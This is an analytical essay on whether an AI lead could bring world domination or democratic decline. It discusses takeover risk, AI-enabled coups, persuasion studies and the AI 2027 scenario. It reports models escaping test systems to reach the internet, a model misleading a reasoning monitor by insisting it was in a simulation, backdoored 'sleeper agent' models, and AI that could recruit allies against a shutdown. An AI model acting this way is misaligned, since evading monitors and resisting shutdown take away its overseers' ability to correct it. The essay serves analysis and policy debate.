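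People could provide much of what the system lacked. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks it could recruit human allies and set people with conflicting goals against each other. If a government then tried to shut it down, the public might not be able to tell whether the AI was causing the trouble or the government was abusing its power. Human allies could have their own reasons for helping, as the Tlaxcalans did when they fought beside Cortés. The AI's helpers would not need to know that they were working for a machine, or they might know and believe that they were in charge.

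A state could not easily match the system's other advantages. Raising and educating a soldier or a scientist takes about twenty years, but copying a trained model takes minutes. Carlsmith notes that computer chips switch about ten million times as fast as neurons fire, and that optical signals travel about a million times as fast as nerve impulses. These figures exaggerate the difference in thinking speed, since a model performs a vast number of operations for each word it writes. Anthropic's models spent 10 to 34 hours on their exercises, but they worked without rest, and a thousand copies could have worked on a thousand targets in that time.

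The OpenAI agents' messages are evidence that many copies of a model can coordinate without anyone planning it. But copies do not automatically share a purpose, because each acts on its own instructions and information. Developers also use some copies to guard against others. For example, Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million records of its models' behaviour to look for further break-ins. This safeguard fails if the copies doing the checking have the same fault they are looking for, or side with the copies they are checking.

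### Christiano's warning

In November 2026, Christiano opened the Hinton Lectures by warning of a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He helped invent the standard method of training AI from human feedback and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. By a takeover he means that AI systems with their own goals would decide what happens on Earth, and that even the American president would be as helpless to stop them as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that Christiano put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

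A few days later, in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026), he put the risk of takeover within one year at roughly 10 per cent, and significantly higher if developers took no precautions that slowed them down. He sees about a one in three chance of superintelligence within that year on the current path. If only a superintelligence could take over, these figures imply that one built without such precautions would have a more than 30 per cent chance of doing so.

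Christiano's estimate for a single year is about twice Carlsmith's original estimate for half a century. Much of the difference comes from how fast they expect AI to advance. Carlsmith gave a 65 per cent chance that AI systems powerful enough for his argument would be possible by 2070, whereas Christiano thinks an intelligence explosion might produce far stronger ones within months. Christiano also doubts that any single method now available has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. He expects better grading of models' work to help for the next few generations of models, and hopes AI systems will then find a solution themselves during the explosion.

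Christiano's numbers are an expert's judgement, and there is no record of past takeovers to check them against. Few people know the technical problem better, and the evidence that models notice when they are being tested supports part of his concern. But no published incident yet involves a system that its developers tried and failed to stop, so his high estimate depends mostly on what he expects from future systems.

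### The case for ordinary safeguards

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject this scenario in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish a system's capability from its power, which depends on what people let it control, so a system can be brilliant at planning and still have no power. They expect people to extend that control slowly, as with earlier technologies. They argue that a system would have to prove reliable in minor decisions before anyone trusted it with important ones, and that a system that followed its instructions in absurdly destructive ways would fail long before then.

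They also think people can keep AI systems in check without first solving alignment. Engineers already know how to limit each program to the access it needs, monitor what it does and stop it automatically when something looks wrong, just as stock exchanges halt trading after a sudden fall in prices. Defenders can also use AI.

The 2026 break-ins partly support them. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the test systems had been cut off from the internet as planned. The filters on one of its public models would have blocked the three it studied in depth, and its newer live monitors reliably catch such behaviour. Ross McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, thinks both the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's incidents show that long-established security basics still decide the outcome.

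But ordinary safeguards can also fail for mundane reasons. Someone misconfigured the test systems without anyone noticing. Anthropic's first search missed the January incident involving Opus 4.6, which the company found only in August. One type of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's insistence that it was in a simulation misled the monitor too. Kop worries that quantum hardware would hide what AI agents are doing, but this monitor failed even though it could read the model's reasoning in plain English.

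The incidents also complicate the idea that people will grant AI systems power step by step, because these models reached the internet by accident, in tests where they ran without their usual filters. A model that recognises tests could also earn trust in minor jobs by behaving well only when it expected somebody to check.

Christiano would add that capability can become power quickly. He thinks even a superintelligence trained entirely inside a data centre could be so capable that people would have very little chance of competing with it. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that such a system would have to act through accounts, machines and people, all of which defenders can watch. Their answer is convincing for systems like today's, because known precautions would have prevented their break-ins, but less so for a system that finds flaws faster than defenders can repair them. Narayanan and Kapoor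 do not expect that kind of superintelligence, so much of their disagreement with Christiano is about how capable AI will become.

### The problem for a state that wants to dominate

As Amadori and colleagues point out, the dominance camp assumes that whoever builds superintelligence can control it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list takeover by a misaligned system among the dangers that a race would pose to everyone, including the winner. Suppose that a government has a 60 per cent chance of reaching superintelligence first, and an even chance of controlling it if it does. The government then has at most a 30 per cent chance of dominating the world, and a 30 per cent chance of building a system that it cannot control and that could dominate it instead.

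Trying harder to win could make these odds worse. A government in a hurry has less time to test each system before using it to build the next, and the secrecy that keeps out rivals also keeps out independent experts who might notice a fault. Christiano worries that if the leading companies cannot protect their models from theft, they may be unable to slow down even when they see the models going wrong, because a rival could steal the technology and continue. He therefore wants the companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can keep their models and research secret.

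A government could reduce the risk by keeping its AI in a sealed laboratory and using it only as an adviser. But it would then lose much of the expected advantage, which comes from letting AI run factories, break into networks and direct large numbers of weapons faster than people can. To use that speed, the government would have to let the system act before any official had checked its decisions. Each new responsibility would also give the system more means to act against the government if their aims differed.

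A state might need to control its AI for only a few weeks to subdue all its rivals, and Bostrom's definition of a decisive advantage requires no more than that. The lasting dominance that Kop fears would be harder to achieve, because the state would also have to keep control of every later, more capable system. If the chance of losing control were 2 per cent a year, the state would have only a 36 per cent chance of keeping it for fifty years.

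## How such an advantage could undermine democratic institutions

A government or an AI system that dominated every state could abolish elections anywhere. Far smaller advantages could also damage a democracy by removing something its institutions depend on.

### What democratic institutions depend on

Democratic institutions let citizens remove their rulers peacefully and limit what rulers can do between elections. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) uses data from V-Dem, a research project that measures democracy around the world. The report calls a country an electoral democracy if it holds free, fair and regular elections, every adult can vote, parties and the press can operate freely, and the winners really hold power. A liberal democracy also has courts and a legislature that can restrain the executive, and laws that protect everyone's liberties equally.

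| What institutions depend on | Why they need it | How an advantage could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Votes that count | Voters must be able to choose freely, and the winner must be able to govern. | Threatening the winner, or deceiving the voters |
| Trustworthy records | Officials and courts must know who has voted and which orders are real. | Forging digital signatures |
| Private communication | Opposition parties, journalists and their sources cannot work if their opponents read everything. | Breaking encryption, or automating surveillance |
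| Officials who can refuse orders | A ruler who wants to cancel an election needs people to enforce the decision. | Replacing those people with obedient AI |
| Leaders who need citizens' work and consent | Citizens can strike, withhold taxes or refuse to fight. | Automating the work |

### Coercion from abroad

A foreign power could leave a country's elections in place but make them matter less. It might threaten to shut down the power grid unless the government changed a policy or dismissed a minister. Elected leaders might comply because refusing would hurt their voters more. If this happened often enough, parties would stop nominating anyone the foreign power disliked.

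Finland experienced something like this during the Cold War, when Soviet pressure distorted its democracy for decades without destroying it. In October 1961 the Soviet Union, which had taken about a tenth of Finland's territory in the 1940s, asked for military consultations. Several Finnish parties had united behind Olavi Honka to challenge President Urho Kekkonen, whom Moscow preferred. Honka withdrew the next month, the Soviet Union dropped its request, and Kekkonen easily won re-election. In 1973 parliament extended his term by four years without an election, partly to reassure Moscow. But Finland kept its competing parties and independent courts, and it is a liberal democracy today.

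Threats can also fail. In 2007, after Estonia moved a Soviet-era monument out of the centre of its capital, Tallinn, attackers flooded the websites of banks, news media and the government with traffic for three weeks (Carmichael, 2025, *Lessons from small and highly-digitalised Estonia*). Estonia did not move the monument back, and it responded with new cybersecurity laws and government bodies. A state with far better AI could do more lasting damage than blocking websites. But it would have to make its demands known to get what it wanted, and the victim and its allies would then know whom to retaliate against.

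An ally could apply this kind of pressure too. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, thinks the United States may end up controlling nearly all of the most powerful AI systems. He told Gultasli in *Tom Davidson*, an interview for the European Center for Populism Studies, that access to such systems could become as essential to national security as talented people are now. A country that depended on American AI for its defence would find it hard to refuse American demands, even if both countries remained democracies. Amadori and colleagues report that some supporters of the dominance view want democracies to use a lead to make other states stop developing advanced AI, and perhaps to promote democratic reform. Even if the leading state had good intentions, it would be making decisions for people who could not vote its government out.

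### Broken secrecy and forged signatures

Estonia also provides the best evidence of what happens when a democracy can no longer trust its digital signatures. Estonians use their identity cards to log in to government and private services, sign contracts and vote online. On 30 August 2017 an international team of researchers warned the government about a flaw in the cards' chips. The manufacturer, Infineon, had chosen the prime numbers for RSA keys using a shortcut that left a pattern in them. An attacker with ordinary computers could use this pattern to work out a card's private key from its public key, then impersonate the owner. The flaw affected about 800,000 cards in a country of 1.3 million people, according to the Estonian Information System Authority's *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017).

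Local elections were less than seven weeks away. Experts estimated that breaking all the affected cards would cost about 60 billion euros (The Baltic Times' *ID card security risk causes no changes in attitudes towards e-voting*), or about 80,000 euros per card. At that rate, stealing 10,000 votes would have cost some 800 million euros. On 6 September the National Electoral Committee decided to go ahead with online voting. The Conservative People's Party appealed, but the Supreme Court ruled that an attack large enough to affect the results was unlikely because of the cost (ERR News' *Supreme Court rejects EKRE's appeal of e-vote in upcoming elections*). The court added that the committee would have to reconsider if new facts emerged, and would have to annul and repeat the online vote if an attack might have significantly affected the result.

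Despite the flaw, voters cast a record 186,034 votes online, 31.7 per cent of the total, up from 21.2 per cent in the previous local elections (Cybernetica's *Record amount of i-votes given via updated internet voting software*). More than 23 per cent of online voters used mobile-ID, a phone-based alternative without the flaw. That was about twice the share in 2015 (Estonian World's *Estonia’s i-voting*).

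Three weeks after the election, the attack looked much cheaper. Ars Technica's *Flaw crippling millions of crypto keys is worse than first disclosed* (2017) reported that the cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange thought fast graphics cards might cut the average energy cost of breaking a key to about $2,000. At that price, stealing 10,000 votes, about 1.7 per cent of those cast, would have taken $20 million of electricity, which a hostile state could easily have afforded. The court's reasoning was sound given what it knew, but the cost estimate it relied on soon fell to about a fortieth of the original.

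On 3 November the government suspended the digital functions of 760,000 cards. Owners could restore them by installing a software update at home or at a police service point. By the end of March 2018 they had renewed 494,000 cards, including 95 per cent of those in electronic use. The government then permanently revoked the digital certificates of nearly 300,000 others. The Estonian Information System Authority's *The majority of electronically used ID-cards were renewed* (2018) reports no known case of anyone exploiting the flaw.

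Estonia was lucky that the researchers who found the flaw reported it, since a hostile state would keep such a discovery secret. The Estonian Information System Authority's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018) acknowledges that the usual warning systems had failed. Postimees' *vulnerability discovered in spring kept quiet* reports that the card's manufacturer, Gemalto, claimed to have told Estonia in June, but that officials called the information very vague. Estonia was also able to switch the cards to elliptic-curve encryption, which their chips already contained. A large quantum computer could break that encryption too, so the same repair would not protect the cards from the first state to build one.

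Most countries still vote on paper, which limits what a forger can achieve, because officials can recount the ballots if somebody tampers with the electronic totals. A forger could do more harm by deleting people from the electoral register or sending officials false instructions on polling day. Officials can correct such fraud if they notice it in time, but a losing candidate could use a real forgery to cast doubt on an honest result.

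Reading private messages may be more useful than forging them, and governments have done it with much simpler tools. Reading the opposition's messages gives a government an unfair advantage but does not guarantee victory. In 2019 someone used the Israeli spyware Pegasus to break into the phone of Krzysztof Brejza, who was running the Polish opposition's election campaign, and state television broadcast doctored versions of his text messages. The governing party won that election but lost the next one, in 2023. Voters in Mauritius also removed a government in 2024 after a wiretapping scandal.

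### Seizure from within

On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. The head of the army's special forces said Yoon ordered him to drag the members out. The general did not obey, and many soldiers moved slowly or avoided using force. About two and a half hours after the declaration, 190 members voted unanimously to end martial law. South Korea remained a liberal democracy because many people did not do what the president wanted.

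Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this protection, because a leader who could replace people with AI would need fewer of them to cooperate. They identify three risk factors:

- Loyalty to leaders: a head of government could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey the leader instead of the law.
- Secret loyalties: someone who helps build an AI system could make it serve them while it appears to serve everyone. If that system then helped design its successors, it could pass the loyalty on.
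- Exclusive access: a few people could have the best AI to themselves, and use it to plan a coup, hack their opponents or design weapons before anyone else could respond.

Suppose a plot needs 20 senior officials, and each has a 90 per cent chance of cooperating. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 will cooperate is 12 per cent. If AI could do the work of 18 of them, the chance that the other two will cooperate would be 81 per cent. Real officials watch each other, so one official's refusal or cooperation can lead others to do the same. AI systems trained to obey would cooperate regardless of what others did.

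Faster crises would also help the plotters. In the interview, Davidson suggests that crises may eventually unfold about ten times as fast, while legislatures still work at human speed. At that pace, South Korea's legislators would have had about 15 minutes to reach the chamber and vote. He would use AI to help democratic bodies gather information and negotiate faster, and he rejects giving one trusted leader the power to act alone.

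Nobody has carried out a coup of this kind, but there is some experimental evidence for the second risk factor. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert weaknesses when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the hidden behaviour. The researchers knew what to look for because they had planted it, an advantage an outside inspector would not have. A secret loyalty to a person, however, would have to work in many unforeseen situations, which is harder than reacting to a date.

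The third risk factor is already present in a mild form. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations for about two months, and companies commonly use new models internally before releasing them. Davidson worries that during an intelligence explosion companies might stop releasing their best systems and use them only for research. Software improvements don't require new data centres, so outsiders might not notice how powerful those systems had become.

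The need for physical force is the main obstacle to such a coup today. AI systems can draft orders, but people still carry most of the guns, guard parliaments and drive tanks. A coup leader would need either large numbers of robots or enough people frightened into complying. AI could help secure that compliance by identifying likely opponents and keeping them from contacting each other.

Developers could also train AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, just as soldiers should refuse illegal orders. However, a system that can refuse its government's orders is harder for that government to control. South Korea's courts took months to settle whether the president had broken the law, but an AI system might have to make a similar judgment within minutes. A narrow rule, such as never acting against a legislature that is trying to meet, would be easier to check than a general duty to defend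 the constitution.

A commenter on *AI-Enabled Coups* expects a coup by people to make a takeover by AI more likely. The commenter argues that the plotters would have to trust AI systems to help them seize power, with few people left to keep those systems in check. If the systems were misaligned, they could take power for themselves.

### Persuasion and deception

An actor that could change enough people's minds could decide an election without forging votes. AI can hold a separate conversation with every voter and answer each objection, however many the voter raises.

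In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 AI models on 76,977 people in Britain, covering 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a model. The version designed for maximum persuasion moved people by about 16 points on average, and by about 26 points if they had disagreed at first. Extra training in persuasion helped much more than tailoring arguments to the individual. The models persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims, but the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

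Opinions about candidates were harder to change. For *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues ran an experiment with 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election. A model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, with 1,530 and 2,118 participants, opposition voters moved by about 10 points.

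These effects are large for political messages, but the participants had agreed to talk to a machine about politics. A campaign would struggle to get most voters to do the same. If it reached 5 per cent of voters and changed the votes of 4 in every 100 it reached, 0.2 per cent of voters would switch sides, changing the margin by 0.4 percentage points. That would have been enough to reverse the 2020 presidential result in Arizona or Georgia, but not in most states. Opponents could also use AI to win some of those voters back.

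A lead in AI may not help much with persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues found that extra training could make a small, freely available model about as persuasive as one of OpenAI's leading models of 2024. Control over what people see and hear could matter more. If most voters relied on one company's assistant for news and advice, the company could influence them without first having to get them to talk about politics, and rivals would not have an equal chance to reply.

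Campaigns already use AI on a large scale. They and their allies spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements in the American midterm elections of November 2026 (Nieman Lab, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads...*, 2026). That was over 3,000 times as much as in 2024, and about 90 per cent of the advertisements came from groups linked to the Republican Party. Some campaigns used AI in place of stock footage, and others produced deepfakes, including a fabricated monologue by a Senate candidate in Texas. By 11 October, researchers at the Wesleyan Media Project had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI, more than 70 per cent of which did not disclose the use of AI (Fortune, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads...*, 2026).

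The Democrats won the midterms anyway, but the advertisements may still have had an effect, since the president's party usually loses seats and nobody knows how the vote would have gone without the advertisements. The spending shows that campaigns find AI useful, perhaps mainly because it makes videos cheaply.

Deception can damage an election even if it changes few votes. In December 2024 Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of the presidential election after Călin Georgescu, a little-known far-right candidate, came first. Romanian intelligence had reported a coordinated campaign for him on TikTok and suspected Russian involvement. Nobody has established how many votes the campaign changed. A pro-European candidate won the new election in May 2025. The court may have protected the election from foreign interference, but it also cancelled millions of genuine votes, which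 gave Georgescu's supporters a reason to distrust the system.

### Gradual loss of human influence

Citizens could also lose their influence without anyone planning it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that economies and states serve people partly because they need people to run them. A government needs its citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars, so it has reasons to educate them, keep them healthy and listen to their complaints. The loss of influence could happen in four steps:

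1. AI becomes cheaper and better than people at most work, so competition pushes companies and governments to use it.
2. Governments come to rely on taxes from AI companies rather than from workers.
3. Strikes, tax revolts and refusals to serve lose their force, and officials find it easier to ignore the public.
4. Companies that profit from AI use their money to shape laws and public opinion, which makes the change harder to reverse.

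Oil states offer some evidence for the second and third steps. A ruler who can pay for police and public services by selling oil needs less from the population. Nord and colleagues rank Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the other Gulf monarchies among the most autocratic countries, but they rank Norway, another major oil producer, among the three most democratic. Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil in 1969, and its voters have made the state save much of the money for them.

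Norway's example is the best reply to Kulveit and colleagues, because it suggests that voters can keep control of wealth they do not produce. But Norwegians still do most of their country's work, and their government still needs their cooperation. If AI did nearly all of that work, voters would have only their formal rights to protect them. Those rights might be enough if courts and security forces still respected them. The danger would be greatest if AI had also replaced the people in those institutions.

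This process could happen in every country at once, even without a hostile state or a misaligned system. A race for advantage would speed it up, because a government that kept people in jobs that AI could do better might fall behind its rivals.

### AI and surveillance

Rulers who need less from their citizens must still prevent revolt. *AI-tocracy* (2023), by Martin Beraja and colleagues, combines data on nearly three million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019 with records of protests and other unrest. Local governments bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest, and places that had bought more of it had less unrest later.

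The second finding could be misleading if calmer places bought more cameras, so the researchers also looked at the weather, which does not depend on what a government buys. People are more likely to protest on fine days, but where governments had bought more of the technology, good weather led to less protest than it did elsewhere. The companies that won the contracts also made about 49 per cent more software products over the next two years, some of them for commercial customers. Political repression therefore helped the industry, whose products helped the government suppress protest.

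This is good evidence that AI helps an existing autocracy survive, but weaker evidence that it can turn a democracy into one, since China already had a powerful police force and no independent courts to restrain it. Beraja and colleagues' *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023) found that autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to import the technology from China, and more so in years of unrest. These buyers did not need a lead in AI, because a stronger government could sell them what they wanted.

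### Erosion without advanced technology

Recent decades give the best reason to doubt that a technological advantage is the main danger to democracy. In most of the democracies that have declined recently, elected leaders did the damage using laws, budgets and loyal appointees, although soldiers seized power in a few countries, including Burkina Faso, Myanmar and Niger.

Nord and colleagues count 44 countries that were becoming less democratic in 2025, home to 41 per cent of the world's people. In 32 of them the government had increased its censorship of the media, and in 30 it had stepped up repression of civil society groups. El Salvador shows how a government can weaken democratic institutions without superintelligence or a quantum computer. President Nayib Bukele's party controlled the legislature, which replaced judges on the Supreme Court. Bukele then won a second term in 2024 despite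 a constitutional ban on immediate re-election, and the legislature abolished presidential term limits in 2025.

Nord and colleagues also report that the liberal democracy score of the United States, the country that leads in AI, fell by 24 per cent in 2025, and that its rank dropped from 20th to 51st out of 179 countries. Only six one-year falls anywhere have been larger since 2000, and five of those happened during military coups. Congress's ability to restrain the president declined most, while election scores stayed stable because V-Dem reassesses them only in election years. The opposition's victory in the 2026 midterms suggests that American votes still count.

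V-Dem's scores rest largely on the judgements of thousands of experts, who may have become more pessimistic. The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng looked at more objective measures, such as how often governments lose elections, and found little sign of a worldwide decline in democracy. The size of the trend is therefore open to dispute, but El Salvador and other clear cases still show that leaders can dismantle a democracy with ordinary tools.

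### What an advantage would add

A technological advantage could make this kind of damage faster and harder to undo. In the current wave of democratic decline, countries have typically taken about a decade to fall as far as the United States did in one year. That slower pace usually gives journalists time to investigate, courts time to object and voters time to change their minds. Elections ended periods of decline in Brazil, Guatemala, Mauritius and Poland. Re: Russia reports that V-Dem's founding director, Staffan Lindberg, thinks autocratic rule today usually takes hold more slowly and less completely than it did in the twentieth century.

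These recoveries depended on resistance that a powerful AI could help a government bypass or suppress. Jair Bolsonaro lost Brazil's presidential election in 2022 and sought military support to stay in power. The commanders of the army and air force refused, and a court later convicted him of attempting a coup. With a loyal AI-run security force, he might not have needed the commanders' support. In Guatemala, Bernardo Arévalo took office in 2024 despite prosecutors' repeated attempts to overturn his victory, partly because Indigenous groups blockaded roads for weeks. A government with better surveillance might have arrested the organisers before the blockades began.

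Such an advantage would also give foreign states more influence. An outside power that wants to bring down a democracy usually needs allies inside it, as the Soviet Union did in Czechoslovakia. A state that could forge official records, read every politician's messages and switch off the power might need fewer allies, though a local leader who wanted its help would still make the work much easier.

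A democracy's own government might gain the advantage, and a country that wins the race can still lose its democracy afterwards. The warning about a hostile state overlooks this risk because it assumes that a democratic front-runner would be safe. Amadori and colleagues note that a state that won an AI race might not remain stable internally. The United States has the best chance of gaining a large lead, but by V-Dem's measure, its legislature had less power over the president in 2025 than at any time in more than a century.

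A company could also hold such an advantage. Private companies own the leading American models and decide who may use them. In the interview, Davidson warns that companies could use superintelligence to undermine democracy and that governments could take it over for authoritarian purposes. If the government took control of the models, voters could in principle remove the people in charge, but a president whom Congress could not restrain would gain a powerful means of avoiding removal. If the companies kept control, the president would not have a monopoly on the models, but voters could not remove the people who controlled them.

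## How plausible the scenario is as a whole, and whether it justifies a race

The scenario requires all five premises to be true, so it can be unlikely even if each one looks reasonable on its own. Writers have tried to judge its overall plausibility by describing in detail how it could happen and by estimating the probability of each step.

### "AI 2027" and the use of scenarios

The best-known scenario of this kind is *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025). They drew on trends, war games, expert feedback and experience at OpenAI. They wrote it one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped it and repeated the process.

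In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates its own research during 2027, and China steals one of its models. OpenBrain's staff then find signs that its newest system is misaligned, and a committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to keep using it. The story has two endings:

- Race: the committee carries on because China is close behind. The system builds a successor that is loyal to it, wins the government's trust and kills nearly everyone in 2030.
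- Slowdown: the committee restricts the system, and researchers build safer models whose reasoning they can read. The United States still reaches superintelligence first, and the small committee controls it.

An AI system comes to dominate the world in one ending, and a handful of Americans could do so in the other, but China does not in either.

A scenario can show that a path from the present to a given outcome is coherent and doesn't depend on an impossible step. It can also show where someone could intervene. In this scenario, better security would have prevented the theft, and a single committee vote determines which ending follows.

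But a scenario cannot show how likely its path is. In the interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland, a co-author of AI 2027, describes a trade-off: vague claims are more likely to be true, but specific ones are more useful to think about. Adding detail often makes a story more convincing even though it makes the story less probable. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this in 1982 with professional forecasters. One group estimated how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off relations the next year. Another estimated how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would then break off relations. The second group gave the higher estimate, even though its event could happen only if the first group's event happened too.

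Specific predictions let people check a scenario as time passes. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, graded its early predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They returned to the task six months later, with Halstead, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

| Prediction in "AI 2027" | What happened |
|---|---|
| The best AI scores 85% on a standard coding test by mid-2025. | It scored 74.5%. |
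| The leading company's revenue reaches $18 billion a year in late 2025. | OpenAI's reached about $20 billion. |
| The leading American company is 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals. | The lead was 0 to 2 months. |
| The best Chinese models are about 6 months behind in mid-2026. | They were about 7 months behind. |
| China's government merges the country's AI projects in mid-2026. | It had not done so by August. |
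| The leading company can keep out criminal gangs and disloyal staff. | The authors doubt that Anthropic or OpenAI can. |

Several of the scenario's failed predictions concern its premise that one actor gains a large lead. The gaps between companies are smaller and security is weaker than predicted, and both make it harder for anyone to get far ahead. None of the predictions that have come due tests whether a lead could be turned into world power.

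In February 2026 the authors thought AI was progressing at about 65 per cent of the scenario's speed, and in August at 70 to 90 per cent. METR then estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this put AI's contribution to research five months ahead of the scenario. They now expect AI that can replace a company's whole research staff to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

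METR's estimate covers one company, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Forecasts based on such evidence can change a lot. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of coding had already moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 over the first months of the year.

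Forecasters at FutureSearch, who had adapted the scenario's models and expected slower progress, wrote a year later that many of its predictions seemed "scarily close" to reality. But Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR's finding is evidence about automating AI research, not about superintelligence. A system could surpass people at AI research and still be held back by a lack of data from other fields.

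In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind puts the chance of an intelligence explosion driven by software alone in the next three years at 10 to 20 per cent, and Kokotajlo puts it at more than 50 per cent. The disagreement is narrower than it sounds, because both think the possibility is serious enough to need a plan.

### Multiplying the premises

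Nobody can measure the probabilities of the five premises, so the numbers in this section are only illustrative. If each premise has a 50 per cent chance of holding, the chance that all five hold is about 3 per cent. If each has an 80 per cent chance, it is about 33 per cent. Someone can therefore find every premise quite likely and still think the scenario will probably not happen. A modest difference in the probability of each premise also produces a tenfold difference in the probability of the whole scenario.

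Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if each one is conditional on the earlier premises holding, as Carlsmith's were. A common mistake is to estimate each premise separately and multiply the results as if they were independent. Suppose there is an even chance of a rapid intelligence explosion. If it happens, each of the five premises has a 90 per cent chance of holding, and if it doesn't, each has a 10 per cent chance. Each premise then has a 50 per cent chance overall, and multiplying those five figures gives 3 per cent. The actual chance that all five hold is about 30 per cent, because the premises tend to hold or fail together.

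Links between premises can also lower the scenario's overall probability. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that an intelligence explosion would make it harder for anyone to stay in control of the leading AI. A faster explosion could therefore give a state a larger lead but a smaller chance of being the one that benefits from it.

Another common mistake is to estimate the probability of one route and treat it as the probability of the harm. A democracy could lose its independence to a state with a quantum computer, to a state with superior AI, or to an AI system that nobody controls. If each route had a 10 per cent chance and the routes were independent, the chance of at least one would be 27 per cent. It would be 10 per cent if they always happened together, and 30 per cent if no two ever did. Combining the chances this way gives the probability of a harm only if every route leads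 to that harm. Adding the chance of a stolen election to the chance of permanent world domination would not give the probability of either.

### Three meanings of "plausible"

People who call the scenario plausible may mean that it is possible, likely, or likely enough to justify precautions.

The AI scenarios are possible in the sense that nobody has found a step in them that cannot happen. Codebreaking alone is a much less plausible route to world domination, because the victims can change their encryption.

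Few people think the full scenario with a hostile state is more likely than not. Kokotajlo thinks people will probably lose control within a few years unless AI companies slow down substantially, but he expects misaligned AI systems to end up in charge rather than a foreign government.

Whether the scenario justifies precautions depends on the size of the harm as well as its probability. If a precaution would remove a tenth of the risk, and the harm would be 1,000 times as bad as the cost of the precaution, the precaution is worth taking whenever the risk is above 1 per cent. If the harm would be only 20 times as bad, the risk has to be above 50 per cent. So it matters whether the damage would be permanent, as it might be under a world dictatorship.

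Rendall and colleagues argue that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. They are responding to Fearon, who thinks planners cannot do much with a threat they cannot clearly conceive. They also quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who compares ignoring the danger to driving towards a cliff and hoping to run out of petrol first.

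Arguing from a small chance of a terrible outcome can seem to justify any expense, even against a one-in-a-billion risk, if the imagined harm is large enough. The argument works best for precautions that are inexpensive and safe, such as post-quantum encryption. Experts give substantial odds of a codebreaking quantum computer within ten years, and the new encryption methods are useful even if the machine comes later. A race to superintelligence is expensive and could itself cause a catastrophe, so its supporters need to show more than a small chance of a terrible outcome.

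### The case for getting there first

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct the argument for racing from four assumptions:

1. Developers can build AGI soon.
2. Whoever controls AGI while rivals do not will have a decisive strategic advantage.
3. A country's safety and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage.
4. Some other country is racing or probably will.

If all four are true, holding back looks like surrender. Aschenbrenner writes that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei proposes that a coalition of democracies scale up AI quickly, secure its own supply of chips and keep them from its adversaries. The coalition would use its lead to build military strength, and would share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it. He hopes democracies could turn even a temporary lead into a durable advantage.

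Supporters of a race also respond to safety concerns by arguing that researchers may need very capable models to learn how to align them, in which case slower progress would delay the solution as well as the danger. Aschenbrenner adds that a country with a "healthy lead" could use part of it to work on safety, whereas a country level with its rival could not pause without falling behind.

This is the best argument for racing, because it applies even to people who fear misaligned AI more than they fear China. But a lead of around seven months does not allow a long pause. An American company that stopped for three months would probably lose its place to another American company well before a Chinese one caught up, so the government would have to make every American company stop. Rendall and colleagues doubt that it wants to, since the Trump administration talks of global dominance in AI and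 has shown little concern about alignment. They add that Aschenbrenner's plan requires the United States to reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war, and then to persuade or disarm China without unacceptable losses. An American monopoly could also empower a dictator at home.

### When racing pays

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum treat the decision as a game between two countries, each of which can race or hold back. They start with the payoffs that supporters of racing seem to have in mind, then revise them in three steps. The table gives one country's payoffs. Higher numbers are better, but only their order matters.

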